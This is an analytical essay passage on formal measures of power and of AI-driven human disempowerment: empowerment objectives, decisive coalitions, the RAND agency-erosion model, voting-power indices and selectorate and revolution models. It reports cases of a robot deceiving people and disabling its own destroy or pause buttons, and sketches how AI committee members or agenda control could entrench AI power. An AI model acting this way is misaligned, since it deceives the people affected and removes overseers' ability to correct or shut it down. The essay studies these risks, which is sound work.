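Heitzig and Potham's measure can rank situations quite differently from empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure (with ζ = 1). The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These environments also favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the quantities they compare would be safe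 for an AI system to maximise.

### Adding people together

A simple total of everyone's bits would not register concentration. Two people with 2 bits each have the same total as one person with 4 bits and another with none. Heitzig and Potham therefore convert each person's bits back into an effective number of options, X = 2^W, and score the group as

−(Σ 1/X)^η

where η (eta) is above 1. They used 1.1 in their experiment, but squaring keeps the arithmetic simple. The equal pair have X = 4 each, so the score is −(¼ + ¼)² = −0.25. The unequal pair have X = 16 and X = 1, which gives −(1/16 + 1)² ≈ −1.13. Nearly all of the difference comes from the person with no choice left.

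The formula also protects a person's last choice between two options. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum of 1/X is 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so no gain by the other can bring the total back down to 1.

A follow-up from August 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), lists conditions that a measure of individual power should meet and proves which formulas meet them. For instance, relabelling the goals or adding a goal that the person can't reach should make no difference. These and two similar conditions force the measure to depend on a sum with one term per goal. If the measure should favour reliable goals, each term must curve upwards as the chance of reaching the goal rises. If delaying every goal equally should never change which of two situations gives more power, each term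 must be that chance raised to an exponent ζ above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that power in two unconnected situations adds up. Anyone who dislikes the formula has to reject at least one of these conditions, which makes disagreement easier to locate.

The follow-up also argues for ζ = 2 on grounds of symmetry. Someone who can choose any of k outcomes then scores log₂ k, and someone who faces k equally likely outcomes with no influence over them scores −log₂ k. The group score also becomes a logarithm, so it is measured in bits. At the gentlest setting Heitzig and Potham discuss, the equal pair scores 1 bit and the unequal pair about −0.09 bits.

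### Incentives its authors admit

Heitzig and Potham concede that a robot pursuing their objective might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. They also concede that it might widen the gap between its power and people's power, and redistribute power among people or over time.

Their 2025 paper describes a case in which a robot manipulates two people, who can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one cooperates, that person has a 1/3 chance and the defector is certain to succeed. If both defect, each has a 1/6 chance. Someone who expects the other to defect therefore does better by cooperating. The robot raises the group score by falsely convincing each person that the other will defect, which leads both to cooperate.

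Another of their examples resembles relative disempowerment. A robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot gives people the ones they can read, because those increase human power. It keeps the rest, because handing them over would only delay opening the next box. People's power grows with every box, but the robot's power grows faster.

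In the follow-up, the robot disables a button that would destroy it but leaves a pause button working, for most of the values that Heitzig and Potham consider. It may disable the pause button too if people would lose a lot of power while the robot was paused. This matters for entrenchment because the more people come to depend on the system, the stronger its reason to stop them from pausing it.

Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase total human power, so it is not clear that they are undesirable. That defence depends on how well the formula measures total power. If the formula leaves out something important about power, the robot will sacrifice it to raise the total.

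### Could the measure describe a country?

Someone would first have to choose the goals. Suppose a citizen can pick any of 16 products and either of two governments, which makes 32 combinations, or 5 bits. If the citizen loses the choice of government but can pick from 64 products, the total rises to 6 bits, and the citizen has apparently gained power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result when some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every state in the model as a goal, so that the analyst no longer chooses the list, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

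Elections cause a worse problem. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win and one citizen's vote makes practically no difference. The citizen has a 1/2 chance of getting each government, so the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½ and the score is −1 bit. If a dictator then abolishes elections and one party is certain to rule, the sum is 1 and the score rises to 0. By this measure, the citizen gains power when democracy ends, because the outcome has become predictable. But the citizen has lost a share in a collective power. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention that one could score groups by the goals they can reach together, in which case a majority of voters would fall from 1 bit to 0. This looks like the right fix, but it requires an account of which groups can settle which decisions, which voting and coalition measures provide.

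The formula also gives the weak less protection as the population grows. At the setting used in the 2025 paper, no single person's gain can make up for another's loss of their last choice, but the combined gains of two people who started with 1 bit each can. Ruling this out for a million such people would require raising the inequality-aversion parameter from 1 to about 20. Gains by people who already have many options count for almost nothing at any setting, so an elite's gains from a takeover would not offset other people's losses.

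The measure also needs a model of the world that gives the chance of reaching each goal, including goals nobody is pursuing. Dahl's p₂ raised the same difficulty. The measure can be calculated directly only for small models, and Heitzig and Potham leave methods for larger ones to later work. They also warn that training might produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, which would lead to wishful thinking about how much power people have.

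Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a more practical measure for people who use a particular AI system. An investigator could use the system's logs to estimate how often users reach the goals they are pursuing and how often goals are met by accident. If users succeed much more often than they would by chance, what they want still affects what happens. But the investigator has to know what each user was trying to do, and the logs show no failures for people who have given up on a goal.

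Moving from gridworlds to institutions takes more than extra computing power. In a country, the effects of a person's action depend mostly on other people's choices, so whoever builds the model has to specify who would obey whom. A gridworld door opens for anyone who pushes it if it is unlocked, whereas a court ruling gets a tenant back into a flat only if officials enforce it. In the coup scenario, a model that assumes a ruler still needs human soldiers will show citizens keeping their power, and a model that assumes machines have replaced the soldiers will show citizens losing it. An analyst can't use the measure to determine which assumption is right.

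Existing work also barely addresses power over other people. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual definition of empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate one person's ability to affect another's power, which makes up most of a dictator's power.

The measure captures disempowerment best of the three parts of Stead and Hobbs's definition. An analyst could count a majority as severely disempowered if their scores for a stated list of goals, including collective goals, fell by more than a stated number of bits. The measure captures acquisition less well. The same formula could score a ruler or an AI system, but the group total ignores the AI system's power and gives almost no weight to the ruler's gains, so both would have to be scored separately. Entrenchment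 could be measured by including the recovery of lost power among the goals. For example, if citizens have close to zero chance of regaining control of taxation within 50 years, whatever they try, the loss is entrenched.

The ruler who commands an unstoppable army and never uses it would go undetected, because V depends on what others are expected to do, and this ruler leaves everyone alone. An analyst who sides with Pettit would calculate V by assuming that the ruler does the worst thing available. Heitzig and Potham already calculate a similar worst case for the robot's actions, but they use it only to predict what the person will try.

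## Measuring power by who can settle a decision

In social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups with conflicting preferences reach decisions, a decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. In an election with 1,001 voters decided by majority rule, any 501 who agree can vote out the government, although a single voter can hardly ever change the result. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive, so a group of 501 is minimal here but a group of 600 is not.

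This definition handles a case that goal-based measures got wrong. They could score the end of elections as a gain for each citizen when the result became predictable, whereas under this definition the smallest group that can choose the government falls from 501 people to one. The definition also covers a ruler who could dominate everyone but never does. It concerns what would happen if a coalition's members agreed on something, so a ruler can be a decisive coalition of one without ever giving an order.

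### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced decisive coalitions and proved a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls startling. Suppose a finite number of voters each rank at least three options, in any order they like, and some procedure combines their rankings into one for the whole group. Three conditions look reasonable. (1) If every voter ranks x above y, so does the group. (2) How the group ranks x against y depends only on how the voters rank those two. (3) If the group ranks x above y and y above z, it ranks x above z. Arrow proved that the only way to meet all three conditions is to copy the same voter's ranking every time.

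Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives a proof that shrinks the decisive coalition until one person remains. By condition 1, all the voters together are decisive. Grossi then shows that however the voters split into two camps, exactly one camp is decisive, and that if two coalitions are decisive, so is their overlap. The claim about overlaps is the surprising one. Suppose coalitions C and D are both decisive, but the people who belong to both are not. Then everyone outside the overlap must be decisive. Now let the voters have these rankings:

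| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| In both C and D | x, y, z |
| In D only | y, z, x |
| In C only | z, x, y |
| In neither | z, y, x |

Everyone in C prefers x to y, everyone in D prefers y to z, and everyone outside the overlap prefers z to x. The collective ranking follows all three preferences, so it forms a cycle, which condition 3 forbids. The overlap must therefore be decisive.

If any decisive coalition is split in two, either the first half is decisive or the group of everyone outside it is. In the latter case, the overlap between that group and the original coalition is also decisive, and this overlap is the second half. One half is therefore always decisive, so repeatedly halving a decisive coalition of eight leads to a decisive group of four, then two, then a single person.

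Real committees avoid dictatorship by breaking one of the conditions, and majority rule breaks the third. If three people rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, two of them prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a circle. With only two options, no circle can form. Grossi presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, for an odd number of voters choosing between two options, majority rule is the only rule that always picks a single winner, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and never makes a winning option lose because it gained a supporter.

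Arrow's theorem doesn't predict that power will drift towards one person, because the shrinking coalitions in its proof are logical steps and don't describe change over time.

### The RAND model

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), RAND mathematician Alvin Moon and RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux use decisive coalitions to study change over time. They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (roughly, which groups can settle a decision), the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many members are human and how many are AI systems). They want the metrics to work for many kinds of decision, so that researchers can compare fields and notice when the erosion of human agency speeds up.

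In this model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. Human disenfranchisement removes people from the decision, as when an agency automates a review panel. With AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group. With AI agenda control, AI chooses which options reach the human members. The model's formal end state is "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". This resembles Arrow's dictator, except that the coalition may have several members.

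Boudreaux described the method in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). The researchers began with groups of humans, added AI members, and looked at how small changes affected the coalitions. Boudreaux cares more about the trend than any single step, because each decision to delegate can make sense on its own while millions of them together can leave no human really deciding anything.

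Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers design tests for this effect, which existing evaluations of AI capabilities, safety and alignment do not cover. They also want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in the decisive coalitions of high-stakes fields, such as military operations and critical infrastructure. Organisations would track how the make-up of their coalitions changes over the years and check whether they could still restore human decision-making. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

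### A committee with AI members

An invented committee shows what the metrics can detect. It has five seats and decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten such groups. Suppose AI systems replace the human members one at a time:

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
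| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat causes the biggest drop in all-human coalitions, from ten to four. With two AI seats, the humans can still win any vote, but only if all three agree. With three, the AI systems can win any vote on their own, and the humans can't win without the support of at least one of them.

The minimal coalitions have three members in every row of the table, so their size does not reflect the shift in power from humans to AI systems. Their size would fall if the committee removed two humans and left the seats empty. Every coalition would still be all-human, but two people could settle what used to take three. Composition therefore tracks a power shift from humans to AI systems, and size gives some indication of how concentrated power is.

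In the last row, AI systems hold every seat, but the committee still has ten minimal coalitions and looks far from the end state. It reaches the end state only if the AI systems act together. If three of them always vote alike, they are in effect one voter, and that voter is the only minimal coalition. A single minimal coalition is not alarming in itself, because a human committee that can act only when all five members agree also has just one, the whole committee.

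### Counting the votes that change the result

How much power AI systems gain by voting together is a question for an older literature. The American jurist John Banzhaf began work on it in 1965, unaware that L. S. Penrose had covered much of the same ground in 1946, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, recount. Penrose's measure assumes that everyone votes yes or no at random, and gives the chance that one voter's switch would change the result:

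ψ = (ways the others can vote that leave the result up to this voter) / (all the ways the others can vote)

The Banzhaf index divides each voter's ψ (psi) by the total for all voters, so that the shares add up to 100%.

In the five-seat committee, the other four members can vote in 16 ways, and in six of those they split two against two. Each member's ψ is therefore 6/16, or 0.375, and each has a fifth of the power. If two of the members are AI systems that always vote alike, the committee effectively has four voters, one of them with two votes. The AI pair determines the result whenever one or two of the three humans vote yes, which is six of the eight ways they can vote, so its ψ is 0.75. Each human's ψ is 0.25. On the Banzhaf index, the pair has 0.75/1.5, or half the power, with two fifths of the seats. Three AI systems that always vote alike have all the power, because they are a majority.

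*Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* compares Banzhaf's index with the better-known Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often each voter tips the result when voters join a proposal's supporters one after another. Both indices give the same shares for this committee, so the shares are not specific to Banzhaf's method.

Counting minimal coalitions gives a different answer. Luther Martin, a delegate to the 1787 convention that drafted the US constitution, attempted a measure that apparently counted the minimal winning coalitions a voter belonged to, according to Felsenthal and Machover. If the AI pair counts as one voter, the committee has four minimal coalitions: the pair with any one human, and the three humans together. The pair belongs to three of them and each human to two, so the pair has three of the nine memberships, or a third. Voting separately, the two AI systems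 would have had 40%. By this count they lose power by working together, even though as a pair they can determine the result three times out of four. An agency audit that counts minimal coalitions should therefore also calculate how often each bloc could change the result.

Counting seats alone can give a misleading picture of power. In 1958, the main decision rule in what is now the EU's Council of Ministers gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed twelve votes to pass. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total eleven, and Luxembourg's single vote could never decide whether a proposal passed.

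Felsenthal and Machover also warn against using the Banzhaf index to compare two different rules. When Spain and Portugal joined, all ten existing members lost power in absolute terms, but Ireland's share of the power rose between 1981 and 1986 because it lost less than most. Penrose's ψ is therefore the better measure for tracking human power while an organisation adds seats or changes its rules.

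How often AI systems would vote alike is an empirical question. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives a reason to expect that they often would. It argues that a few companies and models will probably dominate at first, so a few actors may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. Five seats filled by copies of one model could be much closer to one voter than to five.

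### Influence without a seat

Agenda control is the hardest of the three routes to detect. Suppose that all five members of the committee are human and that they are choosing between three budgets, A, B and C. Two members rank them A-B-C, two rank them B-C-A, and one ranks them C-A-B. An AI system has no vote, but it prepares the papers and presents only two of the budgets:

| Budgets the AI system presents | Winner | Votes |
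|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 3 to 2 |
| B and C | B | 4 to 1 |
| A and C | C | 3 to 2 |

The AI system can get whichever budget it likes without deceiving anyone about the two it presents. All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, and every member still has a fifth of the power. The example needs preferences that form a cycle, as in Arrow's proof. Without a cycle, the AI system has less choice, but it can still block a popular budget by leaving it out.

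Coalition metrics can detect this if an investigator treats the choice of options as a separate decision. The AI system is then a decisive coalition of one at the first stage, whatever happens at the second. Moon and Boudreaux want evaluations to measure when AI shapes which alternatives reach people. But as Boudreaux points out, the members would not know about the options that AI had excluded. Auditors would have to search for those options, perhaps by asking a separate team to list possible budgets without the AI system's help. Letting any member add an option would also weaken the AI system's control, but only over options that somebody thinks of.

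Counting formal seats can also overstate the influence of people who do vote. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish *a priori* voting power, which comes from the rules alone, from actual voting power, which also depends on how people behave. A member who approves whatever an AI system recommends still has plenty of *a priori* power but perhaps no actual power. If three of the five humans do this every time, the AI system controls the committee's decisions even though it has no seat.

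Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI system handles. But override rates are hard to interpret. If officials accept 98% of recommendations, they may have stopped thinking, or the recommendations may be good. The system's power over them depends on what they would have decided without the advice, which is the same unobserved quantity that made Dahl's measure difficult to use. Here an organisation could estimate it by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of cases and comparing the decisions, or by including a few clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials reject.

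### Whose bloc an AI system belongs to

Suppose the two AI members follow the orders of one of the three human members. That official then controls three of the five votes and is a dictator, able to settle every decision alone. This control doesn't appear in the formal count, where humans hold three seats, every minimal coalition includes a human, and one is entirely human. Requiring a minimum human presence would not help, because the committee already meets that requirement.

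To tell this small coup from an AI takeover, an investigator has to know whose instructions each AI system follows when instructions conflict. If the systems secretly follow the instructions of the company that built them, that company controls their votes, though it may have no seat itself. Counting coalitions therefore depends on the same checks for hidden loyalties that defenders against coups already want.

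Control may also come from decisions made during an AI system's development, long before the vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory to analyse people's collective control over those decisions. This complements the RAND model. If the whole population had a real say in how an AI system behaves, an AI seat might represent people better than some human seats do. Counting AI seats as a loss for humans ignores that possibility.

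### Whether people could take the decision back

Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state could be permanent. AI systems would be in control and might choose not to return power. People would depend on them and might lack the skills to take over again. And removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

The mathematics supports only part of the first reason. If a committee decides on its own membership, whoever controls its votes can refuse to leave, and this could happen earlier than the coalition count suggests. Suppose the five-seat committee settles ordinary matters by majority but needs four votes to change its membership. Two AI members that always vote alike can then block any committee vote to remove them. The three humans still win every ordinary vote on which they agree, so they might not notice that they can no longer undo the arrangement. An audit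 should therefore examine the rule for changing the rules separately from the rule for everyday decisions.

But a parliament might be able to dissolve the committee, or its owners might switch the AI systems off. The end state excludes such rescues because its single coalition is decisive for *all* choices, presumably including these. Describing that end state gives no reason to expect these options to disappear, and the definition of a decisive coalition allows an organisation to give two seats to AI systems this year and take them back next year.

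The other two reasons are claims about people and institutions, and they need separate evidence. An economic model that MIT summarises contains one possible mechanism. In the model, people who learn things for themselves also add to a shared stock of knowledge. AI agents that give very accurate answers weaken the incentive to learn, so the shared stock shrinks, even though each person benefits from the answers. The model has a tipping point, a level of general knowledge that a community needs to stay above. Modestly accurate AI can still be a net benefit. The coalition model would need a threshold of this sort, but a model of general knowledge is only indirect evidence about whether officials would forget how to run a tax office.

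*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* assigns a separate number to each of the two. The first, from 0 to 1, is how much effective influence people have at a given time. The second is the probability that they keep that influence or regain it. A committee with three AI seats and a firm date for their removal would score low on the first and could score high on the second. Coalition counts are mainly relevant to the first number. For the second, the most relevant of Moon and Boudreaux's recommendations is to test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. For example, a tax office could try to work without its AI systems for a week and see what fails.

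A committee can settle a matter only if somebody carries out its decision, even when its members are all human, independent and well informed. Suppose five ministers vote to dismiss a general, and the soldiers side with the general. The ministers were a decisive coalition under the formal rules, but they also needed the soldiers' cooperation to enforce the dismissal. Whether soldiers, officials and taxpayers cooperate depends on what the people in charge offer them and how badly the people in charge need their help.

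## Models of why rulers need the people they rule

Several power-centred scenarios rest on the claim that rulers concede income and rights because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and could stop conceding once machines did those jobs. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a historical version of this claim. Industrialisation brought workers together in cities, where they could strike and protest, and modern states came to rely on mass taxation and on people's willingness to fight. According to the essay, no single theory of how this led to democracy is generally accepted. It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered because they overlapped in time. Economists and political scientists can avoid this problem by building models that assume one source of leverage and working out what follows from it.

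### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits. They also affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening the regime. A state that lives on taxes builds schools because educated citizens earn more and pay more. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, gains much less from a school. Drago and Laine expect AI to put every advanced state in the second position:

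1. AI replaces junior staff, then managers, and eventually most workers.
2. Companies earn their money from AI systems, and governments earn theirs by taxing those companies.
3. Spending on people's education, health or wages no longer brings a return.
4. People without earnings can't make effective demands, so they depend on charity.

They think the result would be worse than the oil version, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers. To the common objection that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching, they reply that parents may well want human teachers, but somebody has to pay for the school. A government that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind rivals that did not.

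Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If other countries' revenue starts to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, they write, the curse is taking hold. But Norwegians live well and can vote their government out, so revenue figures alone can't show that citizens have lost influence.

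Steps 1 to 3 remove only the first reason rulers have to look after people, which is the money those people bring in. Step 4 has the same gap as the case for gradual disempowerment, because people without earnings can still vote. To show that voting would no longer protect these people, Drago and Laine need an account of how rulers keep power. Political scientists have two standard ones.

### Supporters a ruler has to pay

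Selectorate theory describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the supporters a ruler must keep satisfied to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine the size of the winning coalition. In a dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a few generals and party bosses.

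Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, use a small example to show why W, the size of the winning coalition, matters. A leader has $1,000 to divide among supporters as cash or spend on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs ten supporters, each would prefer the $100 in cash, but a hundred supporters would prefer the public good because the cash comes to only $10 each. The switch comes at 50 supporters, and below that number everyone outside the coalition gets nothing.

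The larger S is, the less the leader has to pay each supporter to stay loyal. A challenger can promise the whole $1,000 to ten defectors, but once in office will choose a permanent coalition from the whole selectorate, so each defector has only a W/S chance of a place in it. Suppose supporters care only about cash and value next year's payment at 90% of this year's. The leader then has to pay each supporter about $18 a year to prevent defection with a selectorate of 20, but only about $10 with a selectorate of 1,000. Machines that could do a general's job would presumably have the same effect as extra candidates, so the leader could pay the general less even before anyone replaces him.

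The coup scenario fits this model easily. If AI replaces soldiers and officials, W shrinks and the ruler has less reason to provide public goods. The intelligence curse fits less well, because somebody would have to shrink the coalition first. A democracy that automated all its work but kept its elections would still have a large W, since a party would need as many votes to win as before, and its leaders would still gain by providing public goods.

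*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models how leaders respond to a threat of revolution. It splits government revenue into taxes and "free resources", such as oil income or foreign aid, which require little work from citizens. Public goods like free speech and freedom of assembly make citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also help citizens organise a revolt. A threatened leader can either suppress these freedoms or provide more of them to keep people content.

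In one of their simulations, leaders with coalitions of 39 to 662 people face a credible revolt. Below that range people are too poorly organised to rebel, and above it they are too satisfied. Within the range, leaders suppress freedoms if their coalition is smaller than about 494 and expand them if it is larger. More free resources usually widen the range in which revolt is credible and make suppression more likely, since the leader loses less if the population is unproductive.

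Income from AI would count as a free resource to the extent that it needs few human workers, so this model is close to a formal version of the intelligence curse. It is more limited, though, because the damage depends on a revolutionary threat and falls mainly on countries where the coalition is already small. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that data on real governments support these predictions. However, Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that earlier tests of selectorate theory suffered from omitted variable bias, so the effects attributed to coalition size may have come from other features of democracy.

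In the model, a ruler's supporters also have a reason to resist automation. Those who stayed in a smaller coalition would each receive more money, but no supporter can be sure of staying. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite a meeting in July 1979 at which Saddam Hussein, six days after becoming president of Iraq, read out the names of 68 alleged plotters one at a time. Guards took them away, and those who remained cheered. Supporters who expect a purge will usually try to stop it, so a leader has to surprise them. Generals who realise that an AI army could replace them may likewise try to block it.

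### Concessions under threat of revolt

In the other standard model, people outside the ruling group win concessions because they could overthrow it. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) describes a country controlled by a rich elite. Most of the time the poor can't threaten the elite, but a war or depression occasionally gives them a chance to revolt. The elite could calm them with money, but the poor know the payments may stop when the crisis passes. In a very unequal country, temporary payments aren't enough, so the elite gives the poor the vote, which lets them decide future taxes.

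The elite may later take the vote back. High taxes make a coup more tempting, and unequal countries tend to vote for high taxes, so inequality both brings democracy about and destabilises it. If the elite can use repression, it may refuse to grant the vote in the first place when inequality is very high. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, calls the power of people without formal rights "de facto" power, which comes from their capacity for unrest and revolution. The elite has to leave these people well enough off that they choose not to use this power.

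Automation can do harm in more ways in this model than in selectorate theory, because even a country with voting rights isn't safe. Voting rights work as a promise only while the elite would find it difficult to take them back. If AI made a coup easy, the promise would be worth little. Citizens who expected this would do best to bargain early, while they could still make trouble.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that Acemoglu and Robinson's model treats the poor as a single block, so the elite can't buy off only some of them. The model also makes revolution an outside shock rather than something revolutionaries plan. Because it treats the poor as a block, it ignores that each person could stay at home and still benefit from a revolt that others fought. If that keeps most revolts from happening, past rulers may have made concessions for some reason other than fear of revolt.

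Even so, a stripped-down version with invented numbers helps to separate two kinds of loss. Suppose citizens act together, receive everything that is left if a revolt succeeds, and receive nothing if it fails. They revolt if

p(1 − μ)Y > their present income,

where Y is the country's output, μ (mu) is the share that the fighting destroys, and p is the chance of success. To prevent a revolt, the elite must let them have at least p(1 − μ)Y. With μ at 0.3 throughout, the results are:

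| | p | Y | Citizens must receive | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.5 | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| AI only raises output | 0.5 | 500 | 175 | 35% |
| AI only makes revolt harder | 0.1 | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| AI does both | 0.1 | 500 | 35 | 7% |

In the last row, citizens have the same income they started with, but the elite's income has risen from 65 to 465. The citizens' share is p(1 − μ), which doesn't depend on output, so growth can protect their income without increasing their bargaining power. If p fell to 0.01, output would have to reach 5,000 to keep their income at 35.

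These figures are the least that citizens can insist on, and a generous elite might give them more. If it gave them 100 in the last row, they would be almost three times as rich as before AI, but they could insist on only 35 of the 100 if the elite changed its mind. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, they would be relatively but not absolutely disempowered.

The whole result depends on how far p falls. Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, notes that the East German secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end of the regime, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. With AI, a government could watch everyone at a fraction of the cost. GeekWire's *Etzioni on AI* describes a study of China which found that local unrest led governments to buy facial-recognition AI, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This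 suggests that p can fall, but it doesn't show by how much, or whether the same would happen in a country with independent courts.

The formula also leaves out labour. Citizens in this example have leverage only because they can fight, whereas the leverage of strikers depends on how much output they can stop. If workers can stop 60% of an output of 100, the elite should be willing to pay them up to 60 to return. If automation raises output to 500 but workers can stop only 5% of it, the most they can win is 25. Automation could therefore weaken the power to strike without affecting the power to revolt, and cheap surveillance could weaken the power to revolt without affecting the power to strike. The intelligence curse is most convincing if both happen.

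### What recent models add

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, deliberately explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Owners of capital and workers have always depended on each other. Carvalho argues that once AI and robots end this dependence, elites have an incentive to reverse reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. People might also invest less in their own skills if they have to compete with AI. Human productivity would then collapse, and the economy might shrink instead of growing rapidly.

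The argument assumes that AI can replace nearly all labour and that elites accepted the reforms because they needed workers. But Carvalho also says that democratic institutions rest on empathy and national identity. Elites' no longer needing workers doesn't alone explain why that empathy and identity would disappear, so the argument also depends on its further claim that elites will cut themselves off from everyone else.

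*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which some of the rich might still need everyone else as customers. People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each oligarch owns the technology for mass-producing one good. AI replaces all skilled workers, which cuts costs but wipes out the middle class that bought the more luxurious goods.

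An example with invented numbers shows how the oligarchs' interests diverge. Suppose every good sells for $1 and costs 50 cents to mass-produce, and workers earn $10 each. Without redistribution, they buy the first ten goods on the list. The owner of good 8 already sells to every worker, so he wants no tax. The owner of good 12 sells nothing and would favour a tax of one third on all oligarchs' profits. The tax would be paid out as a basic income, raising each worker's income to $12, just enough to buy good 12 as well. An oligarch who can't get a high enough tax may prefer to preserve the middle class by blocking AI.

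If a single oligarch decides policy, the outcome depends on what that oligarch sells. If the oligarchs compete by lobbying, makers of necessities can outbid makers of luxuries because they have larger markets, but if lobbying also sets the tax, there is no redistribution. Saint-Paul assumes that the oligarchs hold political power, so the model can't show that AI would give it to them. Saint-Paul also assumes that unskilled workers keep their jobs and that the oligarchs' own purchases are too small to matter. Drago and Laine doubt that customers will remain important. They expect companies to trade land, energy and computing power with one another while cafés and other businesses that serve ordinary people fade away.

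Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a different loss, that of officials' ability to question what AI recommends. AI systems that compete for attention push governments towards visible crises, governments hand more decisions to AI to keep up, and human expertise withers. If C is this human capacity, then

C next year = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U),

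where D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and U is 1 if people's capacity goes unused that year and 0 if it doesn't. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year, leaving about 16% after ten years. Sahoo reports that governments would reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 40 to 50 with the slowest rates of decay.

Capacity (C) can never grow in the equation. A government can at most hold it steady, by delegating nothing and keeping everyone in practice. Changing the two rates alters the speed of decline, but can't test whether officials could retrain, because the equation rules that out. The equation also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under a full set of reforms. As support, Sahoo cites US budget data in which federal spending on prevention falls from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. AGI was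 not making those decisions, so the figures can't test the effect of delegating to it. They also look unreliable, since Sahoo puts the $150 billion at about 86% of all federal spending, and the government spent well over $2 trillion that year.

Workers' savings help to pay for investment in automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026), Edhan and Hellman model when automation could continue without those savings. They call this point "automation breakaway". It arrives when saving out of the income from machines and AI covers the full cost of maintaining and extending automation. Suppose owners and workers each receive 50 out of an output of 100, owners save 40% and workers save 10%, and the automation programme costs 24 a year. Owners save only 20, so the programme needs workers' savings too. If owners' income rises to 62, they save 24.8 and can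 pay for the programme alone.

Breakaway can happen even if automation makes the economy slightly smaller. If output fell to 98 and owners received 61 of it, they would save 24.4, which is still enough. The shift of income from workers to owners makes up for the lost output, because only savings from owners' income count towards breakaway. At that point, workers may still be doing much of the work, and their total pay may even be rising. The model contains no government, so it shows how an economy could stop needing workers' savings, but not what would happen to workers' rights.

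Edhan and Hellman also show that many jobs can still need people after AI can do most tasks. If a job disappears only when AI can do all five of its core tasks, and the tasks AI can do are spread independently across jobs, then automating 90% of tasks leaves people in 41% of jobs. Automating 99% leaves people in only about 5%. Workers' power to strike might therefore last a long time and then drop quickly.

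### Wages, ownership and citizens' own AI

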